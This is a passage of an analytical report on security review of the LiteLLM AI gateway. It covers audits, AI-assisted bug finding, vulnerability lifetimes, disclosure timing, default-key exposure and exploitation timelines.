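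Attackers who study a published fix can exploit whatever it left unrepaired. In *2022 0-day In-the-Wild Exploitation…so far*, Maddie Stone (2022) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software, reviewed the 18 flaws known by mid-June 2022 to have been used in attacks that year before a fix existed. She reported that at least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched, and that four were variants of flaws that attackers had used the year before. Stone concluded that more thorough patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the 18. By the end of the year, Google had counted 41 such flaws, 17 of them variants.

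These figures cover only flaws that attackers used and defenders caught, and attackers have good reason to start from a known flaw, so the figures don't mean that half of all patches are incomplete. Most of the flaws were also in browsers, phones and operating systems, which attackers probably search harder than most guardrail projects. But someone attacking a gateway can read its published fixes just as easily, and LiteLLM's first repair to its key permissions also left variants of the flaw in place.

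Project Zero's count also included a flaw that developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, completely fixed in 2013 and accidentally restored in 2016 while reorganising the code. It stayed there until January 2022, by which time attackers were using it. LiteLLM faces a similar risk as it rewrites its gateway in Rust, because a developer can reproduce everything a Python function visibly does and still omit a check added years earlier after a security report.

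## What outside audits and AI code analysis found afterwards

If a developer drops an old permission check in a rewrite and no test covers it, the flaw stays until someone looks for it. Paid auditors and bounty hunters do this, and in 2026 AI models made the search much cheaper. Their findings also show what earlier reviewers missed. If a flaw was already in the code when a maintainer merged it, everyone who read that change missed it.

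Each flaw found later lowers the share that review can have caught, so later searches are a useful check on optimistic estimates. An audit alone can't give a detection rate, because it finds only the flaws that review didn't catch. Some of these flaws don't count against the original reviewers, since safe code can become unsafe when somebody changes another part of the program.

### LiteLLM under closer inspection

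LiteLLM has had a lot of outside scrutiny since its compromise in March 2026, from Veria Labs, the auditor it hired, and from bounty hunters. Dholakia and Jaffer set the rewards at $1,500 to $3,000 for a critical flaw, such as a supply-chain compromise, and $500 to $1,500 for access to protected data without a valid key. That isn't much for weeks of expert work, so the programme probably suits people who expect to find something quickly.

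The audit didn't find every flaw at first. The SQL injection in the key-checking code remained after the first round of fixes until a bounty hunter reported it. Two other outsiders, Le The Thang and Kim Ngoc Chung, reported a flaw that could let strangers reach management functions on gateways with a particular configuration. LiteLLM fixed this second flaw in version 1.84.0 and strengthened the fix in later patches.

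The company also publishes monthly totals:

| Period in 2026 | Security fixes | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks to late May | 89 | Veria's scanner reported 78 |
| Four weeks to late June | 24 | Not given |
| July | 38 | 12 for exposed secrets, 11 for access control, 6 for guardrail bypasses, 5 for unsafe outgoing requests, 4 for dependencies |
| August | 79 | 25 for access control, 23 for credentials and personal data, 21 for general hardening, 10 for budgets and limits |

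The May figure of 89 flaws, from Dholakia and Jaffer, is the most informative. The fixes went out together in one release for existing users, so most of the flaws were probably in code that somebody had already approved. The four totals add up to 230, but the published case histories cover only ten of LiteLLM's flaws, and those ten may not be typical of what its reviewers missed.

Some of the 230 fixes didn't address flaws that reviewers had missed. Dependency updates fix code from other projects, and "general hardening" can mean adding a precaution where nothing was wrong. The categories also changed between July and August, so it isn't possible to tell whether guardrail bypasses became rarer.

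The monthly totals fell sharply in June and then more than tripled by August. If auditors had searched equally hard each month and the developers had added no new flaws, the totals should have drifted downwards. The most likely reason for the increase is that LiteLLM put more effort into security over the summer, but its developers were also adding about 140 features a month.

Researchers at Wiz searched the same code without being hired to. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how they used Claude Code to look for features that take user input and pass it to something that executes it. This search was much narrower than reviewing whether a change is acceptable, and it led them to three parts of the gateway. In the part that connects models to outside tools, a caller who failed the key check could still get a valid session (CVE-2026-59822).

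The second was the custom-code guardrail, where Obsidian had reported the same production-path flaw in February. The third was a feature that forwards requests to any address an administrator chooses. LiteLLM doesn't consider that a vulnerability and didn't change it. That position is defensible because only administrators should control the feature, but it means two honest auditors could report different numbers of flaws in the gateway.

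The most thorough search may turn out to be Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI. Trail of Bits engineers search open-source projects with OpenAI's models, check the results themselves and help write the fixes. According to *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026), they found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week in June. They filed 51 public issues and opened 64 pull requests, 37 of which maintainers quickly merged. These numbers exclude reports sent privately.

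LiteLLM announced the end of its own engagement on 23 November, and the full list of promised fixes and advisories is due between 14 and 21 December. The list won't reflect only Trail of Bits' work, because the engineers also dealt with reports from independent researchers. The advisories will be much more useful for judging LiteLLM's reviewers if they identify who found each flaw and which version introduced it.

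### The scan on every pull request

Since May, LiteLLM has required a security scan on every pull request. Veria's AI examines the change, Semgrep looks for known dangerous code patterns, and zizmor checks the project's automated GitHub workflows. Of the three, only the AI is likely to detect that a new kind of request skips a guardrail. LiteLLM also compares its dependencies and server images with lists of known flaws, but this can't reveal a new flaw in the gateway's own code.

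The best evidence of what the scan achieves is the 78 flaws that Veria's scanner reported in May. That total doesn't separate flaws found in open pull requests from flaws found in merged code. Most were probably in merged code, since LiteLLM counted them among vulnerabilities it had patched. To judge how well the scan checks proposed changes, we would need to know how many flaws it stopped and how many auditors later found in changes it had passed.

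LiteLLM says false alarms never block a merge, so someone has to decide which alarms are false, and may decide wrongly. If the scan flags 75% of flaws and maintainers mistakenly dismiss a fifth of the correct warnings, the check stops only 60% of flaws.

Veria Labs also has three jobs at LiteLLM. It audits the gateway, supplies the AI that scans each change, and helps the maintainers assess bug bounty reports. This is efficient, and the company must know the code well by now. But if its people tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, all three checks may miss it. That makes the separate review by Trail of Bits more valuable than another by Veria would have been.

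### Old flaws in heavily reviewed software

Flaws can go unfixed for years even in projects that are older and more strictly reviewed than LiteLLM, which is young and changes quickly. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated how long flaws had stayed in 11 open-source projects before developers fixed them. The average was about four years. It was about two years for Chromium and seven for OpenSSL, both of which have had far more expert attention than any guardrail project.

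The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. If L is the average lifetime, the share of flaws still in the code after t years is

e^(−t/L).

After one year, 61% of Chromium's flaws and 87% of OpenSSL's would still be there. If flaws in an AI gateway last as long as those in Chromium, most of the ones its developers added last December are still undiscovered. The real share could be higher, because the researchers could measure only flaws that people eventually found.

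When flaw lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, a flaw that has survived for five years is as likely to be fixed in the next year as a new one. Age alone therefore doesn't show that code is safe. The researchers also found no significant difference in how long different kinds of flaw lasted within a project. Chromium OS reviewers caught some kinds much more often than others, but a flaw's kind seems to have little effect on how long it lasts once it gets past review.

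A larger but rougher study, *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, reports shorter lifetimes. Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues traced 3,663 flaws in 1,096 GitHub projects. Half of the flaws stayed in the code for at least 511 days, through nine changes. If these lifetimes are also exponentially distributed, a median of 511 days corresponds to an average of about two years. The dates are approximate because only 68% of the links between flaws and earlier changes were right in a sample the researchers checked.

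Two of their other findings fit LiteLLM well. Developers mostly introduced the flaws during maintenance work such as bug fixing, and often when they had a heavy workload. They mostly removed the flaws by adding new input checks, which suggests that the original mistake was often a missing check.

Bug lifetimes may be getting shorter in at least one big project, the Linux kernel. Jon Corbet found in 2010 that security flaws in the kernel lasted about five years on average, according to *Security bug lifetime* (kees, 2016). Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* reports a January 2026 study of about 125,000 bugs, very few of them with CVE numbers. The share that developers found within a year rose from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022. The study attributes much of this improvement to automated tools, including one that feeds the kernel many unusual inputs, and some to having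 more reviewers.

The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. Bugs introduced in 2022 that nobody has found yet are missing from the data, so 69% is too high. The 0% is also hard to believe, because the study relied on notes in which developers name the change that caused a bug, and they may seldom have written such notes in 2010.

AI models have since found flaws much older than any of these averages. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports a 23-year-old OpenBSD flaw that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. It must already have been there near the end of Ozment and Schechter's study, and two more decades of auditing didn't remove it. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, where automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.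 The start-up AISLE found all twelve flaws fixed in OpenSSL's January 2026 release, some dating from around 2000.

Companies that sell AI models have a reason to publicise the oldest flaws they find, so average ages are a better guide to how long a typical flaw lasts. The oldest finds show that a serious flaw can survive decades of expert review, but that doesn't mean the review was useless, since nobody knows how many other flaws it removed.

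AI can also catch flaws while they are new. Google's Big Sleep agent found one in the SQLite database in 2024, before it reached an official release. OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the developers fixed three within days of introducing them. If projects searched every change this well, the average lifetime of a flaw would fall a lot, though mainly for the kinds that models are good at finding.

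Many of the best-known discoveries were memory errors in C or C++ programs. Python prevents most memory errors, and a gateway's worst flaws tend to be logic errors instead. The models that Yang and colleagues tested found only about half of such errors. A search that works well on an operating system may therefore miss more flaws in LiteLLM, which is written in Python.

The published results include less information about false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that its models produce "a high volume of false positives" but gives no rate. In Linux, the models flagged hundreds of issues and automatically produced working demonstrations for 32 of them. The rest may include equally serious flaws, harmless ones and false alarms.

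### Estimating what nobody has found

Two independent audits can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one audit finds 20 flaws, a second finds 15, and five are in both lists. The second audit found a quarter of the flaws that the first had found. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 15 flaws are a quarter of the total, which must be

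20 × 15 / 5 = 60.

The auditors have found 30 different flaws between them (20 + 15 − 5), which leaves 30 of the estimated 60 still to be found. When the overlap is small, a difference of a few shared flaws changes the estimate a lot. With three flaws in common instead of five, the estimated total would be 100, and with eight it would be about 38.

It also assumes that the second audit was equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first had found it. In practice, some flaws are easier for any auditor to find. Suppose a gateway has 30 easy flaws and 100 hard ones. The first audit finds half of the easy ones, the second finds a third of them, and each finds 5% of the hard ones. On average, the first will find 20 flaws and the second 15, with about five in common. The auditors would again estimate a total of about 60, which implies that 30 remain. The true total is 130, so about 100 remain.

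Different researchers seem to find the same flaws. X41, Obsidian and Wiz all found flaws in LiteLLM's custom-code guardrail. In May, two days before a hacking contest, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found. According to OpenAI, the patch led to the withdrawal of five of the six registered Firefox entries, which would make sense if several teams had been relying on the same flaw. AI may make this overlap more common, since many auditors now use the same few models.

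LiteLLM's May figures show how far off an estimate can be. The company patched 89 vulnerabilities, the scanner reported 78, and the fixes resolved 58 advisories on GitHub. If the 78 and the 58 all belong to the 89, at least 47 flaws must be in both groups. Treating the groups as two audits gives a total of at most

78 × 58 / 47 ≈ 96,

so no more than about seven flaws should have been left. LiteLLM made another 141 security fixes over the next three months. New code and precautionary changes account for some of them, but the two groups were probably never independent, because Veria may have filed its scanner's findings as advisories.

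The formula can also overestimate the total. If the developers fix everything from the first audit before the second begins, the two audits will have no findings in common and the formula will give an infinite total. The same happens if the two teams agree to examine different parts of the code. To get a fair estimate, a project would have to give both teams the same version, keep their results separate, and compare the lists at the end. LiteLLM's auditors worked on different versions over eight months, so their results can't easily be combined in this way.

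### Public fixes and private ones

Anyone can search LiteLLM's code without permission, including an attacker with the same AI model Wiz used. A public fix makes the attacker's job easier, so users who haven't upgraded are at greater risk than before its release.

LiteLLM therefore sends its most severe fixes to customers first, through a private registry that it announced on 27 October and opened on 12 November. It still releases less severe fixes directly to the public.

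The registry protects customers, but people who use the free version stay exposed throughout the private period without knowing it, while more people learn about the flaw. Much of the gateway is written in Python, which most customers can read as easily as LiteLLM's staff can, so an attacker with access to one customer's copy could work out the flaw from the fix.

A long private period is much riskier than a short one. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker learns of the flaw, through a leak or by finding it independently. The chance is 13% over two weeks and 45% over two months. Rescorla's argument for keeping flaws quiet depended on rediscovery being rare. AI has made it quicker to build an attack from a published fix, which strengthens the case for private fixes. But it has probably also made rediscovery more common, which is a reason to keep the private period short.

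The most prominent test of this in 2026 involved PHP, the language that runs most of the world's websites. In August, the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP. OpenAI's second post, *Patch the Planet*, says that Wiz independently found the same flaw and another one. A group of companies and maintainers then spent two months preparing the fixes in private. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

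The secrecy lasted almost to the end, but Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the process broke down when the patches were released on 21 October, with companies around the world rushing to install them and many sites already offline as a precaution. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI has since proposed based on the experience, in which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. For LiteLLM, that would leave the decision with a company that also sells early access.

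Even so, two months of private work gave PHP's maintainers time to write and test the fixes, and website owners would have been much worse off if Calif had published right away. LiteLLM's registry seems reasonable for a flaw that lets strangers take over a gateway, as long as the public fix follows within days.

### Too many reports

AI has also made it easy to send maintainers unchecked reports. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* describes maintainers as inundated with AI-generated fixes, most of them useless. The best-known result is the end of the bug bounty for curl, a data-transfer program built into a huge number of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped the payments at the end of January 2026. In the previous year, fewer than one report in 20 had described a real vulnerability.

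If a report takes two hours to check and one in 20 is real, a maintainer spends 40 hours for each real flaw found. A filter that removed 80% of the false reports and 5% of the real ones would reduce this to ten hours, which a small project might be able to manage. The real reports lost to the filter would probably be fewer than those an exhausted maintainer would overlook.

Trail of Bits found that duplicates are the easiest reports to filter out. False alarms and exaggerated severity are harder, because models rate everything as critical unless told how to judge it. A written account of what the project does and doesn't treat as a flaw helped most. A gateway needs this document more than most programs do, given that Wiz and LiteLLM disagreed about the forwarding feature.

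In the four weeks to late May, LiteLLM closed 96 advisories on GitHub, more than three a day, and fixed 58. If the 58 are among the 96, it closed the other 38 without a fix, perhaps because they were duplicates or mistaken. Dholakia and Jaffer had promised in April to respond within five business days to reports sent through GitHub. When a project receives many poor reports, a good one is more likely to go unanswered for weeks, as Obsidian's did.

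Patch the Planet reduces the load on maintainers by having engineers confirm each security finding before a maintainer sees it, and curl was one of the first projects to join. This moves the work to people with the time and training for it, but it depends on OpenAI and Trail of Bits continuing to pay. The process can also be very fast. When Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python networking library, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. That was good for users, but it left little time for anyone to check that the fixes were complete.

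## What scans and attacks on running gateways show

A fix protects users only after they install it, even if maintainers merge it within hours, and an operator's settings can still leave an updated gateway open to attack. If two companies run the same reviewed version of LiteLLM with different settings, a stranger may be able to take control of one gateway but not the other.

A setting can also switch off a limit that the operator thinks is working. According to LiteLLM's *Quickstart*, a gateway without a database never enforces its overall budget, because it can't load the running total. An operator who sets a limit of $100 can spend past it, and the only warning is a line in the log when the server starts.

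LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* advises operators to keep the gateway on a private network where possible and install a specific stable version. It also advises them to disable a shared administrator login that is on by default, because the gateway's records can't show which person used it.

### Wiz's scan

In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 publicly accessible LiteLLM gateways and found that 294 (9.6%) either required no key or accepted the example master key in LiteLLM's documentation. Expert Insights reports that 191 required no key, which leaves 103 that required one but accepted the example. The master key gives full control of a gateway, so an attacker could take over any of those 103 without exploiting a flaw in the code.

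An open gateway also makes other flaws more serious. Anyone who had read the documentation had a valid key to the 103 gateways. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) had assumed strangers would lack such a key when they reassured users that strangers couldn't exploit two of the flaws fixed in version 1.83.0. Shriki points out that the production-path flaw in the custom-code guardrail, which required administrator privileges, was effectively open to everyone on gateways with the example key or no login.

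The 9.6% applies only to gateways exposed to the internet, which are probably a small minority because LiteLLM is so widely installed. The share of private gateways that accept the example key could be lower if their operators are more careful, or higher if they feel safe enough on a private network to leave the key in place.

Some of the 294 may not have been worth attacking. People trying out LiteLLM may not have connected any paid models, and security researchers run decoy servers that imitate carelessly configured ones. If 50 of the 294 were decoys, the share among real gateways would be about 8.1%.

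The figure is also getting old. Expert Insights wrote in September that nearly one in ten public gateways "still accepts the default key", but Wiz had made the measurement seven months earlier. Since then, a supply-chain compromise and several widely reported flaws have given LiteLLM's users reason to check their settings.

### Who answers for the example key

LiteLLM's stated position in the spring was that operators were responsible for setup mistakes. Its security policy at the time, *Data Privacy and Security*, described attacks that depend on these mistakes, such as those on a gateway with no master key, as "explicitly not in scope". This is sensible as a rule about which reports the company will handle, since someone could otherwise have sent it 294 separate reports about open gateways without telling the developers anything new.

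The rule is harder to defend for the example key, because some operators who used it were following instructions. In March, LiteLLM's *Gateway Quickstart* had readers copy the key into their settings and start the server, and none of those steps mentioned replacing it. A ready-made setup file that LiteLLM offered in July included a comment telling users to replace the key before any real use. But LiteLLM also suggested a single command that downloaded and immediately ran the file, which means many users would never have seen the comment.

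One of the main findings of Wiz's researchers was that, by default, a gateway with no authentication set up gave every caller administrator rights, although this has no CVE number. LiteLLM changed that behaviour when it fixed the production-path flaw, so it evidently thought some problems outside its policy were still worth fixing.

The best argument for holding the project responsible is that LiteLLM can fix the problem by changing a few files, while thousands of operators would each have to remember to replace a key. If the operators of 97% of the 3,074 gateways remember, about 92 gateways will still have the example key, which is close to the 103 that Wiz found.

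LiteLLM has changed the default in its main guide, the Quickstart. By 23 November, the guide generated a long random master key, and its setup file wouldn't start the gateway without one. Wiz had reported on 9 September that LiteLLM still shipped with the example key, so the change probably came this autumn. The new default should prevent both kinds of open gateway among new users who follow the guide, but existing gateways will keep their old key until somebody replaces it.

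Checking that a key exists is also weaker than checking that it is hard to guess. DeltaLLM, another open-source gateway, refuses to start with a placeholder key and requires at least 32 characters. But LiteLLM's old default wasn't unusual. The *Quickstart* guide for OpenGateLLM, a French government gateway, has users start the server with a master key that anyone could guess.

Attackers do try common default keys. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports about 3,900 requests from 73 addresses to the administrative functions of its decoy servers, including guesses at such keys. Criminals can also make money from an open server without exploiting a flaw in its code. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a group that searched for AI services with no login, tested them, and resold access to more than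 30 model providers at a discount.

### The race between fix and attack

The SQL injection in LiteLLM's key checking (CVE-2026-42208) is the best-documented case of attackers exploiting a published flaw. Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* dates the fixed version to 19 April 2026. LiteLLM published its advisory on its project page the next evening, and on 24 April GitHub added the advisory to its global database, which supplies many automated warning services. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reported that the security company Sysdig saw the first attack early on 26 April.

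News reports gave the delay as 36 hours, which is correct counting from 24 April. The delay was more than five days from LiteLLM's own advisory and about a week from the fix. The 36-hour figure is reasonable for users who rely on automated warnings, but an attacker watching the project had the full week to prepare.

The attacker went directly to the parts of the database that hold keys and knew LiteLLM's names for them. This suggests that the attacker, or an AI model the attacker used, had read the public code, which supports Anderson's point that openness helps attackers too. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker later used a stolen key.

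The US National Vulnerability Database published its entry on the flaw, *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, on 8 May, 12 days after the first recorded attack. The same day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. Federal agencies must deal with each listed flaw by a set date, in this case three days later.

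The dates are less clear for CVE-2026-59822, the flaw that let callers without a valid key reach the gateway's connections to outside tools. Expert Insights says LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.84.0 in April. But The Hacker News (2026) dates the stable release of an earlier version, 1.83.14, to 2 May, so the developers probably merged the fix or issued a test version in April.

Wiz's decoy servers recorded an attack using this flaw on 7 July, the day before the publication date in NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail* (2026). The attacker may not have found the flaw independently, because the fix had been public for weeks and Corgea, a code security company, refers to a disclosure in June. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* concludes that attackers often start from the fix, before a flaw has a CVE number.

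X41 published the weakness in the custom-code guardrail's sandbox before LiteLLM had a complete fix. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that the first attempts to exploit it reached Zenity's decoys within days.

| Flaw in LiteLLM | First public notice | Complete fix available | First recorded attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak guardrail sandbox (CVE-2026-40217) | 8 April | 22 April | About 15 April |
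| SQL injection in key checking (CVE-2026-42208) | 20 April | 19 April | 26 April |
| Access to tools without a valid key (CVE-2026-59822) | June or 8 July | April or May | 7 July |

The first attacks may have happened before these dates, since an earlier attack on a real gateway could have gone unrecorded. Decoys are also poor evidence of how much damage attackers did, because they show what people tried against a server set up to attract attacks, and some of those people may have been other researchers.

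A third LiteLLM flaw on CISA's list, CVE-2026-42271, probably did more harm. It lets a user run commands on the server through a function for testing connections to tools. CISA listed it on 8 June with a federal deadline of 22 June, according to Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV*. Attackers used the flaw to install cryptocurrency-mining software on Wiz's decoys.

That flaw normally requires an account, but attackers could exploit it without one by combining it with a flaw in Starlette, a separate open-source web framework. Wiz says that outside researchers have linked the combination to the Qilin ransomware group. CISA added the Starlette flaw to its list together with CVE-2026-59822, according to the agency's notice as reproduced by Viry.cz. LiteLLM's maintainers could have reviewed all of their own code and still missed the Starlette flaw.

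CISA's list is a useful minimum for deciding what to repair, but it is a slow warning. CISA added CVE-2026-59822 on 2 September, 57 days after the attack on Wiz's decoys. Automated forecasts can also be misleading. On 21 November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) still showed a 0.8% chance that attackers would exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, next to a notice that attackers had already exploited it. An operator who ranked repairs by that forecast might have left this flaw until last.

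### How quickly users update

How much these attacks matter depends on how many gateways were still running the old version when the attacks began, and the accounts don't include that number. Wiz confirmed that hundreds of public gateways were vulnerable to CVE-2026-59822, but if that count comes from the February scan, their operators had no fix to install at the time.

A simple model shows how much the missing figure matters. Suppose users take T days on average to install a fix and, as with the lifetimes of flaws, the delays follow an exponential distribution. The share of gateways still exposed t days after the fix is

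e^(−t/T).

The first recorded attack on the key-checking flaw came about 7 days after the fix. Expert Insights puts the gap at ten weeks for CVE-2026-59822.

| Average delay in updating | Still exposed after 7 days | Still exposed after 70 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 61% | 1% |
| 60 days | 89% | 31% |

Most users would have been exposed to the first attack on the key-checking flaw in either case. For the other flaw, the result depends almost entirely on how quickly users update. The model's assumptions about late updates are probably too optimistic, because some gateways have no one maintaining them. Clark notes that development teams often install gateways without their company's normal security review.

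Security companies evidently think many old versions are still running. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reported that Check Point warned users in October about two flaws that LiteLLM had already fixed by version 1.83.9, from April. Check Point's advice included testing whether users with limited roles are actually limited, which is sensible because one of the flaws was a missing permission check that no setting would have revealed.

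Installing every new version immediately also carries risk, since that is how many users received the malicious release in March. The three-day cooldown that PyPI recommends would have worked reasonably well in April. A user who followed it would have installed version 1.83.7 on 22 April, four days before the first recorded attack. A two-week cooldown would have left them exposed for a week after that attack.

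LiteLLM shares its most severe fixes privately. It also now emails paying customers seven days before it discloses a large or major security update, so they have time to test the new version before relying on it.

An update also can't undo an earlier theft. Clark advised anyone who had exposed an affected version of the gateway to the internet to assume it was compromised and replace every key stored in it. Dholakia and Jaffer recommended searching the database's history for signs of an attack. Clark's advice is safer, because a missing or incomplete history could hide an attack, but replacing every provider's key is a lot of work for a company that may have lost nothing.

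### What an outside scan can't test

Wiz's scan doesn't show whether the guardrails on those 3,074 gateways worked. A gateway that rejected the example key could still have had every guardrail switched off. To test whether the guardrails caught a credit card number in a prompt, for example, the researchers would have had to send prompts through other people's gateways, at the owners' expense, and to know what each owner wanted to block.

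Scans of LiteLLM also can't show whether closed-source gateways are safer. A vendor that runs its own gateway can update every customer at once, and it may never publish an advisory for a flaw that only its own staff had to fix. Outsiders usually can't see which version the vendor is running either. To compare the two kinds fairly, researchers would need to run both with the same rules and attack them in the same way. Counting entries on CISA's list wouldn't be a fair comparison, because that count, like the number of advisories, depends on how much attention a product gets.
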